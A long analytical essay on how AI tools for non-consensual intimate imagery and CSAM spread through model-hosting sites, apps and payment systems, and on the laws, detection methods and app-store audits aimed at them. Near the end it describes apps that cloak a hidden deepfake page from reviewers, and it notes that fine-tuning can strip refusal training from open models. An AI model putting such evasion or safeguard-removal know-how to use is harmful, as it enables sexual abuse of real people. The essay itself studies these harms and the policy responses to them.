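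Hugging Face was slow to respond. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 the company removed only some of the models whose addresses Transformer had sent it. Kamachee and colleagues write that some of the re-uploaded models remained accessible for nearly five months despite multiple requests. They cite 404 Media, but its article appeared in July, too soon after the ban to support that figure, and the requests it describes were for comment. The figure may come from a later check. It more plausibly reflects how long the oldest surviving copies had been up than how long Hugging Face typically takes to handle a complaint.

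Other Civitai users took their models to Tensor.Art, another hosting site. That July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies could pressure both sites because both depended on them. The adapters on Hugging Face were free downloads, so card companies had no sale to block.

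### The two sites in late 2026

Civitai regained card payments by separating work-safe content from sexual content. In August 2025 it introduced a work-safe version of its site, and in October it made this a standalone platform that accepted cards. Sexual content stayed on the main site, where users needed a different kind of credit to generate it. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* reports that in April 2026 Civitai moved sexual content to a separate address that accepted only cryptocurrency. Sogni sells a competing service and has an interest in making the change sound inconvenient, but Civitai's notes from November 2026, reposted in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, confirm that the second address exists.

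Card companies have thus pushed sexual content out of the part of the business that uses cards, but it continues elsewhere. The rule on real people is stricter. Terms quoted by Ding and colleagues prohibit content based on any real person's likeness "in any context". In 2025 Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent, which might allow models of real people to return.

How well Civitai enforces the ban is uncertain. By November 2025 it scanned text and images, tried to detect celebrities, worked with the child-safety group Thorn to detect child sexual abuse material, and asked users to rate pictures in a moderation game. The game was still running a year later. Users submit millions of ratings a month, but rating how explicit a picture is does not show whether the person in it is real or has consented. Civitai has published no error rates for the system as a whole, and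 it does not list generating test pictures from each uploaded adapter among its measures.

Controls at hosting sites show signs of gaps. In early 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reported MIT Technology Review's finding that old deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available on Civitai. LoRA adapters featured in 86 percent of the deepfake requests, so an old response could contain a working tool. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often appear in the names of models for NCII or CSAM, and found over 29,000 models. Some of the words are also common in the names of harmless models, and the researchers do not treat a match as proof of a model's purpose.

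Hugging Face still had a rule against non-consensual sexual content in July 2026, but an audit that month by Bouchaud and Semenzin found almost no moderation in the image tools that people can run on the site. They left out private and restricted tools and did not test how Hugging Face handles adapter files. They also point out that the site helps users compare and benchmark the tools, as well as storing them.

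The audit drew official attention beyond the letter from Senator Hassan. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The company had acknowledged a gap in July, but that does not show that anything has changed since.

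### Which other companies could act

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred sources and sorted the technologies behind AI-made NCII into 11 categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, interfaces such as apps and chatbots |
| Distribution | Social networks, websites and other channels for sharing images |
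| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, critical service providers |
| Money | Payment processors |

In this scheme, Civitai and Hugging Face are developer platforms, and the critical service providers include companies that supply cloud computing, domain names and logins. OctoML, Civitai's cloud computing provider, dropped the site days after 404 Media's investigation, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

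A few large suppliers serve many abusive websites. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 undressing websites. Of these, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Each company could refuse service to dozens of sites without examining any model. The websites could switch suppliers, but the alternatives might be slower, more expensive or less familiar to customers.

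Search engines could also make a large difference. Genevieve Oh, the researcher who counted Grok's pictures, ran about 6,000 Google searches for deepfakes of 100 public figures. The first page of results included a website for sexual deepfakes in 99.69 percent of the searches. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search companies to steer people away from such material, and asked card companies and digital payment services to cut off its sellers.

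Past removals suggest why action by one company often fails. In 2018 Reddit closed a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many moved to a dedicated website. The site grew to over 650,000 users before it shut down in May 2025, after an unnamed service provider withdrew permanently and the site lost data. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* concludes that making such images was still as easy as ever. The closure removed a place to share images and get advice, but the generators and undressing services kept running.

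When several suppliers offer nearly the same thing, restricting one shifts users to the others. If three sites host an adapter and one deletes it, users can still get it from the other two. An app that loses its place in search results may still reach customers through advertisements. Ding and colleagues recommend studying these connections because hardly anyone has measured how an intervention in one category affects the others. The Civitai ban would be a good case to study, but researchers have not yet shown how it changed the number of abusive images or apps.

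### Do obstacles reduce abuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them, and that many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. They are responding to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that partial measures are useless because a single unsafe model or surviving mirror is enough to defeat everyone else's precautions.

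Both positions fit a simple model. Suppose there are several ways to make an abusive image, and the easiest takes effort c₁ while the next easiest takes c₂. Let G(c) be the share of would-be perpetrators who are willing to make an effort of c. If a company removes the easiest way, and everyone knows about the next one, the share who go ahead falls by

G(c₁) − G(c₂)

If a mirror is equally convenient, c₂ equals c₁ and the removal achieves nothing. If the next option is much harder and many people have little patience, the same removal could prevent a lot of abuse. Companies may also need to act together. In the model, when three sites are equally convenient, removing the adapter can reduce abuse only if all three do it. In practice, people do not know every option, so a single removal may stop someone who knew of only that site.

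The disagreement is thus about numbers nobody has measured. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on piracy as evidence. In a 2023 study, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. In another, people made more legal purchases when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

The two cases are alike in an important respect, because the pirated files were still online, just as the copied adapters were still on Hugging Face. Fewer people used the pirated files once they became harder to find, which is direct evidence that an obstacle can have an effect without being impassable.

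But the 11 to 14 percent does not tell us how much piracy fell. Let L be the number of legal sales and P the number of pirated copies before the change, and let g be the growth in sales. If each extra sale replaced one pirated copy, piracy fell by the fraction

gL / P

If there were as many pirated copies as sales, the implied fall in piracy is 11 to 14 percent, and if there were four times as many, it is about 3 percent. The true fall could be larger, because some people may have stopped pirating without buying anything. So the figure cannot be used even as a rough estimate of how much NCII a similar measure would prevent.

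Pirates also have the easy alternative of paying for the film. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular classmate has no lawful way to get one, and might give up, settle for a picture of an invented adult, or search harder than a pirate would. A pirate also has to find each new film, while someone who downloads an adapter once can use it indefinitely. Making adapters harder to download therefore does little about people who already have the file.

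The point about minors is plausible but needs more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school. That figure shows that the problem is common in schools, but not what share of perpetrators are minors or which tools they use. An unskilled teenager seems more likely to use an app that needs one photograph than to install a base model and look for an adapter. Deleting adapters would affect that teenager only if it made the app worse, and the app's operator may already have copies of everything it needs. Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces undressing apps to the models behind them.

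For this reason, I think the friction argument supports action by search engines, payment companies and the apps themselves more strongly than it supports deleting model files. Deleting files should matter most for people who can run a generator at home but would not train their own adapter. Users of the forum that Cui, Wu and Zhang studied shared links to thousands of models, which shows that such people exist.

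The determined CSAM offenders whom Creţu, Kireev and colleagues describe are at the other extreme. For them G hardly falls as c rises. They can also train an adapter and share it privately, which lowers the effort for everyone in their circle. A measure that deters most teenagers could leave this group's output almost unchanged, so the most serious abuse might not fall as much as the total number of perpetrators.

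Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early decisions have lasting effects. The web dataset behind Stable Diffusion appeared in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its compilers released a cleaned version in August 2024. People still use the models that developers trained on the original. This is a good reason to act before release, but it also shows that later removal does little about copies already in use.

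### Lawful users and open research

Civitai's ban removed many models that harmed nobody. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might well have wanted them for satire. The ban also stops people from sharing adapters of their own faces. The payment companies' earlier demands had even less to do with NCII. They covered images of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people, which could be ordinary scenes from a thriller. Card companies can impose such rules without a public hearing or an appeal, and a site that depends on them has little choice but to comply.

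Removing all sexual content would also block legitimate uses. Kamachee and colleagues note that consenting adults can use the same capabilities that others use for abuse, and that some jurisdictions may protect such images as free expression. A site that cannot verify consent will either allow some abuse or prohibit some lawful use.

The best case for open hosting is that open models spread control over an influential technology among many people, and small developers and academics can build on them without permission from a large company. Much safety research also depends on open models. Researchers needed the weights to show that erased concepts return after fine-tuning. Hawkins, Wagner and others used public listings to count adapters depicting real people, and 404 Media used a public index of the copies to trace them. If strict rules drive files into private groups, some of the abuse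 may continue where nobody can count it.

This is a strong argument for hosting base models and general tools, but a weaker one for hosting adapters that depict named people without their consent. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 4 percent of the Hugging Face models and 18 percent of the Civitai models depicted real people. A site could remove these and keep most of its collection. Researchers who need to study them could apply for access, as they do for other sensitive data. A rule limited to likenesses would still remove some satire and miss adapters of unrecognized private people, but it would leave base models and nearly all the research on them unaffected.

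## Controls on services, app stores and tool makers through law

Civitai banned models of real people because it wanted to take card payments again. A law can also bind companies without that incentive, but legislators first have to decide which act to prohibit. Mai and colleagues compare the law of England and Wales with US law and distinguish five acts: making an abusive image, possessing one, sharing one, supplying a tool or service that makes them, and supplying instructions. Unlike laws about images, laws about tools can apply before an image exists, but they have to distinguish an abusive tool from an ordinary photo editor that may contain the same models.

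### Making and sharing images

England and Wales prohibit making or sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. American federal law is narrower. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

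Someone who makes such an image of an adult at home and never shares it does not break this law. Some states also punish making the image. Arkansas, for example, punishes knowingly making a realistic nude deepfake of an identifiable person without consent.

The federal act also covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users. Since May 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If the act covers a hosting site, the site's duty would extend to an explicit sample picture posted beside an adapter, but not to the adapter itself, because it is not a "visual depiction".

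The law on child sexual abuse material is stricter. England and Wales prohibit making, possessing and sharing it, including drawings and cartoons that meet a separate threshold. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict a real, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene synthetic depictions. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic or other value, so a classifier cannot determine it from the image alone.

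These offences might cover adapters if a file of weights counted as an image. Official guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. But a zip file returns the exact picture that went in, while a model usually does not reproduce its training pictures. Mai and colleagues cite a study that searched a model's output for 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures and found only 109 near copies. An adapter trained on 20 pictures might well retain more of each one, but most of the research concerns base models. The British government evidently thought the image offences did not cover models. According to its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it was legal to possess a model fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse material, but illegal to possess the pictures it produced.

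### How the laws define an abusive tool

The simplest test is capability: a legislature could prohibit any tool that can produce an abusive image. That would cover a great deal of ordinary software, because most face-swap modules and inpainting models can produce such an image if the user supplies the right pictures, and so can many base models. None of the laws below relies on capability alone.

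The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) prohibits developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A developer with any other genuine purpose therefore falls outside the ban. A defendant is not liable for someone else's misuse of the system, and has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is $80,000 to $200,000.

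Two other Texas laws impose liability on companies connected to the tool. S.B. 441 extends civil liability for sexual deepfakes to websites and payment processors, according to an analysis from the Texas Legislature. H.B. 581 makes the operator of a website or app liable if people use it to make deepfakes of minors. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, describes it as the first American law to hold the operator liable.

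The Tennessee House's *House Bill 769* (2025) covers software "designed for the purpose of" creating sexual material that includes a minor. The bill as introduced gave courts seven factors to consider in deciding what a tool was designed for, including the defendant's statements, the tool's instructions and advertising, expert testimony, and whether the tool has legitimate uses. Possession, distribution and production are all felonies, with production the most serious. Tennessee Courts (2025) list the law as in effect from July 2025.

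The first of two new offences in England and Wales, in force since 29 June 2026, concerns intimate images of adults. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which presumably includes an adapter. The offence depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, so a maker cannot escape liability by claiming a private, innocent purpose. Mai and colleagues, by contrast, describe the British approach as based on intent. A maker has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

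A separate exemption protects online services that host users' files, provided the service did not know what a file was and removes it promptly once it does. A hosting site therefore does not have to inspect every adapter to comply with this law, but it risks liability if it ignores a well-supported complaint. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and organisations, so a foreign operator may not be covered unless a court finds that it supplied the tool in England or Wales.

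The second offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and, unlike the adult offence, covers possession. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it applies only to generators "made or adapted" for that use. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. As of August 2026 the government had not brought the offence into force.

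Minnesota regulates services by what they do for users. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since 1 August 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture. To nudify is to realistically show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. The ban applies whatever the owner's purpose, but it exempts tools that require "technical skill" from the user. The civil penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can also sue.

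The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025), which became Act 827, lets the attorney general sue the developer or provider of a prompt-based image generator that someone used to make an unlawful deepfake, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". An injured person can also sue them, but the text does not repeat the safeguards condition for these private suits.

The table applies each test to four tools. It assumes the adapter draws ordinary portraits of a named adult and the website removes clothing from uploaded photographs. No court has ruled on these cases, so the answers are based on interpreting the statutes.

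| Test | Base model | Adapter of a named person | General face-swap module | Nudifying website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it produce an abusive image? | Often | With a suitable base model | Yes, given a nude picture | Yes |
| Was abuse its sole intent? (Texas) | No | Rarely | No | Probably |
| Was it designed to make abuse images of minors? (Tennessee) | No | No | No | Depends on the evidence |
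| Would a reasonable person say it was for making intimate images? (England and Wales) | Probably not | Depends on the circumstances | Probably not | Yes |
| Does it nudify without the user's skill? (Minnesota) | Depends on how people run it | Unclear | Depends on the app around it | Yes |
| Is it prompt-based and short of safeguards? (Arkansas attorney general) | Possibly | Unclear | No, if it takes no prompt | Only if it uses prompts |

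Every approach can cover at least some nudifying websites, though the Texas approach might not cover one that also offered a genuine background remover. Adapters are much harder to cover. Suppose a fan posts an adapter for generating images of an actor alongside red-carpet portraits, and someone else posts an identical file on a forum for sexual deepfakes. Under the English test, a court can treat the two uploads differently, even though inspecting the weights could not distinguish them. But the court needs to know the circumstances, and there may be no evidence of them when a file is found on a seized hard drive.

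Minnesota's definition is hard to apply to pictures generated with an adapter, because it compares the finished picture with "an original unaltered image" and the user may start from a prompt without any photograph. A court might treat the adapter's training pictures as the originals, or decide that the definition does not apply.

The exemption for technical skill also makes liability depend on how a tool is packaged. An inpainting model might be exempt if people must install and configure it, but not if they only have to upload a photograph. A ready-made workflow falls between the two. But the statute defines the skill as something the user applies in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output", and installing software arguably does none of these. On that reading, a downloaded program that undresses the person in a photograph with one click would be unlawful even if it was hard to install.

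### What a court would have to measure

Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the new generator offences in either country. In future prosecutions, advertisements and messages may be the best evidence of a tool's purpose. Without them, a prosecutor might try to show that the model itself is specialised for abuse.

One proposal they discuss is to base liability on whether fine-tuning added a harmful capability that the base model lacked. Let r(S) again be the rate of abusive pictures from a set of parts S. The uplift from adapter a on base model m is then

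U(a) = r({m, a}) − r({m})

Comparing a model's output with and without an adapter gives a clear answer when that adapter alone supplies the capability. The comparison is less useful when the capability comes from a combination. Suppose a base model produces non-consensual intimate images of a particular person in 80 percent of attempts when it has both a likeness adapter and a nudity adapter, and never when it has only one of them. Each adapter has zero uplift when added alone to the base model, but removing either one from the full set lowers the rate by 80 percentage points, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. The English offence partly avoids this problem because it includes "facilitating" the creation of an image, so a prosecutor does not have to divide responsibility between the adapters. The prosecutor still has to show what the component was for.

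Another drawback of measuring r directly is that an investigator would have to generate new intimate images of a victim to confirm that an adapter produces them. Some methods avoid this by examining the model's internal behaviour. Gaussian probing feeds random noise through a base model with the adapter attached and records the network's internal responses. A classifier then tests whether those responses resemble the ones from adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material. The method never produces a finished picture, so a hosting site could in principle use it to screen uploads. But it detects a category of content, and for NCII the court also needs to know whose likeness the adapter contains.

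Other researchers try to find out what a model was trained on. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular picture was in the training set, often by measuring whether the model handles it unusually well. These tests work better on small adapters that have closely fitted a few pictures than on large base models. But the investigator must already have a picture to test, and a criminal court would need extremely few false matches, which existing methods do not reliably achieve.

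Even the finished image can leave doubt about who it shows. Mai and colleagues report that people and face-recognition software judge identity differently, and no guidance specifies how close a likeness must be. The statutes also define identifiability differently. A person can be identifiable by a unique birthmark under the federal act, and by personal information displayed with the picture under Minnesota's law, so a poor likeness captioned with a classmate's name could count as identifiable in Minnesota.

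### Permission to test

The same laws can make it a crime to test whether a safeguard works. Hanson (2025), a British government minister, argued in a letter about the bill that developers who cannot test their models for abusive output do not know when their safeguards fail. The United States has no statutory exemption for such testing.

Britain is setting up a legal defence for people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The Crime and Policing Act lets the government authorise this testing and attach conditions to the permission. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but in November Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational.

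The offences it can cover include making an intimate image of an adult without consent and making or possessing a generator of child abuse images, but not making or adapting a generator of intimate images of adults. A tester who only prompts a model would not need protection from that last offence. But testing an open model properly also means fine-tuning it, and a tester who undoes the safeguard this way may have adapted the model into such a generator.

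Such a tester could also argue that a reasonable person might conclude the model was for research. A tester who kept the model on a secure machine and then deleted it could claim to have taken all reasonable steps against misuse. The government can add the missing offence by regulation. Until it does, a cautious laboratory has a reason to leave fine-tuning out of its tests.

### The European Union's ban

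The European Union's ban on nudification apps, part of its AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. Apps that remove people's clothing without consent may not be on the EU market "unless they include adequate technical safeguards" against non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, according to a European Commission memo quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. The maximum fine is €35 million.

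The exception applies to a general photo editor that has the capability but reliably blocks abusive use. For a hosted service, an authority can test whether the measures are "adequate" by uploading suitable pictures and checking the results. WIRED lists refusal training, content classification and abuse detection among the expected measures, and an operator can run all three on its own server.

An open editing model is a harder case, because users can undo its refusal training and leave out its classifier. Refusal training could be adequate if authorities judge the model as released, but probably no current open model that edits photographs of people would pass if they judge it by how people can be expected to use it. The quoted wording allows either reading, and the choice will decide whether the ban has much effect on open models.

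The first evidence on enforcement comes from the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis, who checked the ten most popular nudification websites and could still reach nine of them from at least two EU countries. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten. Eight sites removed items of clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. The only protection was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

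These results appeared within two days of the ban taking effect. They show that most of the leading operators had not complied in advance, even though legislators had approved the rules in June. They show almost nothing about what enforcement can achieve, because national authorities had not had time to investigate or fine any site. Repeating the test after six months would give a much better measure of that.

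Enforcement will probably be difficult. Each member state appoints its own enforcement authority, but Belgium, Austria and Croatia had reportedly not done so. Only two of the ten sites are registered in the EU or connected to it. A large fine does little to deter an anonymous operator outside the EU with no assets in Europe, so authorities may have to act through the companies that provide these sites with hosting, logins and payment processing.

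### The challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's Senate voted 65 to 0 to prohibit access to nudification technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minnesota Senate adopted Bill prohibiting access to nudification technology (HF 1606)* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which often opposes restrictions on speech, supported the bill in *HF 1606* (2026). But xAI, whose Grok image editor had flooded X with sexualised images the previous winter, sued to block the law in late July, days before it took effect.

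In *Nudification stories*, Masnick and Moody set out the free-speech objections to the law. They are committed critics of it, though they accept that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping this abuse. They object mainly that the law applies even when the person depicted consents. Its definition of "intimate parts", taken from the state's criminal code, also includes the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to show her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying.

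xAI also argued in court that the law applies even if the provider does not know about the misuse and nobody shares the image. The law has no exemption for medical, artistic or political images, and no protection for providers that try to prevent abuse. The company compared it with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing real intimate images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld the earlier law in 2020, finding it narrow enough partly because it required intent and lack of consent and exempted several kinds of legitimate speech.

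The state's case begins with accounts, collected by legislators, of people using these tools to abuse others, mostly women. A law against sharing pictures would not help someone whose classmate makes pictures of her and keeps them private, and a law that required proof of the provider's intent would not cover general-purpose editors such as Grok.

Omitting a consent requirement is defensible because services have no easy way to verify consent, and the sites in the European audit relied on a tick-box. A flat ban avoids relying on such weak checks, but it also prohibits some harmless pictures that people make of themselves, and it offers no protection to an operator that works hard to prevent abuse and sometimes fails. Legislators could fix the second problem without requiring proof of consent, for instance with a defence like the English one for taking all reasonable steps.

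As of early September, the law was in force and the federal district court had not ruled on any of this, including the law's constitutionality. Judge Donovan Frank had refused a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. The state argued that xAI had waited too long, and the judge gave the delay great weight both times. The governor had signed the bill on 7 May, so xAI prepared its challenge in less than three months, which Masnick and Moody regard as an ordinary time for a constitutional case. A defeat for the state could discourage other legislatures from using a functional test, even if the law's real defect was its lack of exceptions.

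### What app stores can test

A website can move to another country, but a phone app generally has to go through Apple's or Google's store, where the company can test it before listing it and remove it later. When Daffalla, Chao and Zeng audited face-swap apps, Apple had no equivalent to Google's rule on generative AI. In October 2026, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules against hidden features.

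Apple announced the change three days after the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, asked it to comment on an investigation, published as *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). The group's researchers created four accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated pictures of women. The stores blocked a few of the most obvious search terms, but the accounts could still download a total of 135 apps that undressed the woman in a picture or put her into a pornographic image or video. Parental controls did not prevent this, because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps.

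The investigation reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. The downloads average about 41 million per app, which suggests that the list includes some very popular general editors and video generators. The total includes downloads for any purpose, so most of the people who downloaded the apps may never have used them to undress anyone. It also does not show how many of those people were children.

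That shows the investigators judged apps by what they could do, while the term "nudify app" suggests something designed for abuse. It does not weaken the main finding, which is about what the stores let a child install. Capability is a reasonable standard for an app store, because the store can require a working filter without establishing a developer's motives, and a general editor can add one and stay. After the researchers contacted it, Google suspended some of the apps and restricted more search terms. Apps removed from the stores continued to work on phones that already had them.

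Testing is less useful when an app behaves differently for the tester. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into more than 400 connected apps and web domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons. After installation, each app sent a server details such as the user's language and how the user had found the app. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its innocent version or a hidden page for making sexual deepfakes from uploaded photographs. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who investigated the network, found that the hidden version seemed to appear when users arrived through one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram.

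A reviewer who opened the app directly would therefore have seen only the disguise. Apple said the apps complied with its rules when they were reviewed, and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps loaded. The stores could catch more of these apps by retesting them after approval and by reaching them through their advertisements, as the researchers did.

That would require help from the company that sells the advertisements. Meta said it had banned the operator from advertising in 2025, yet Bouchaud found tens of thousands of explicit advertisements linked to the network in 2026. After WIRED shared the list of domains, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts, and Apple removed 19 apps. At its peak, the network registered about 30 new app websites a week.
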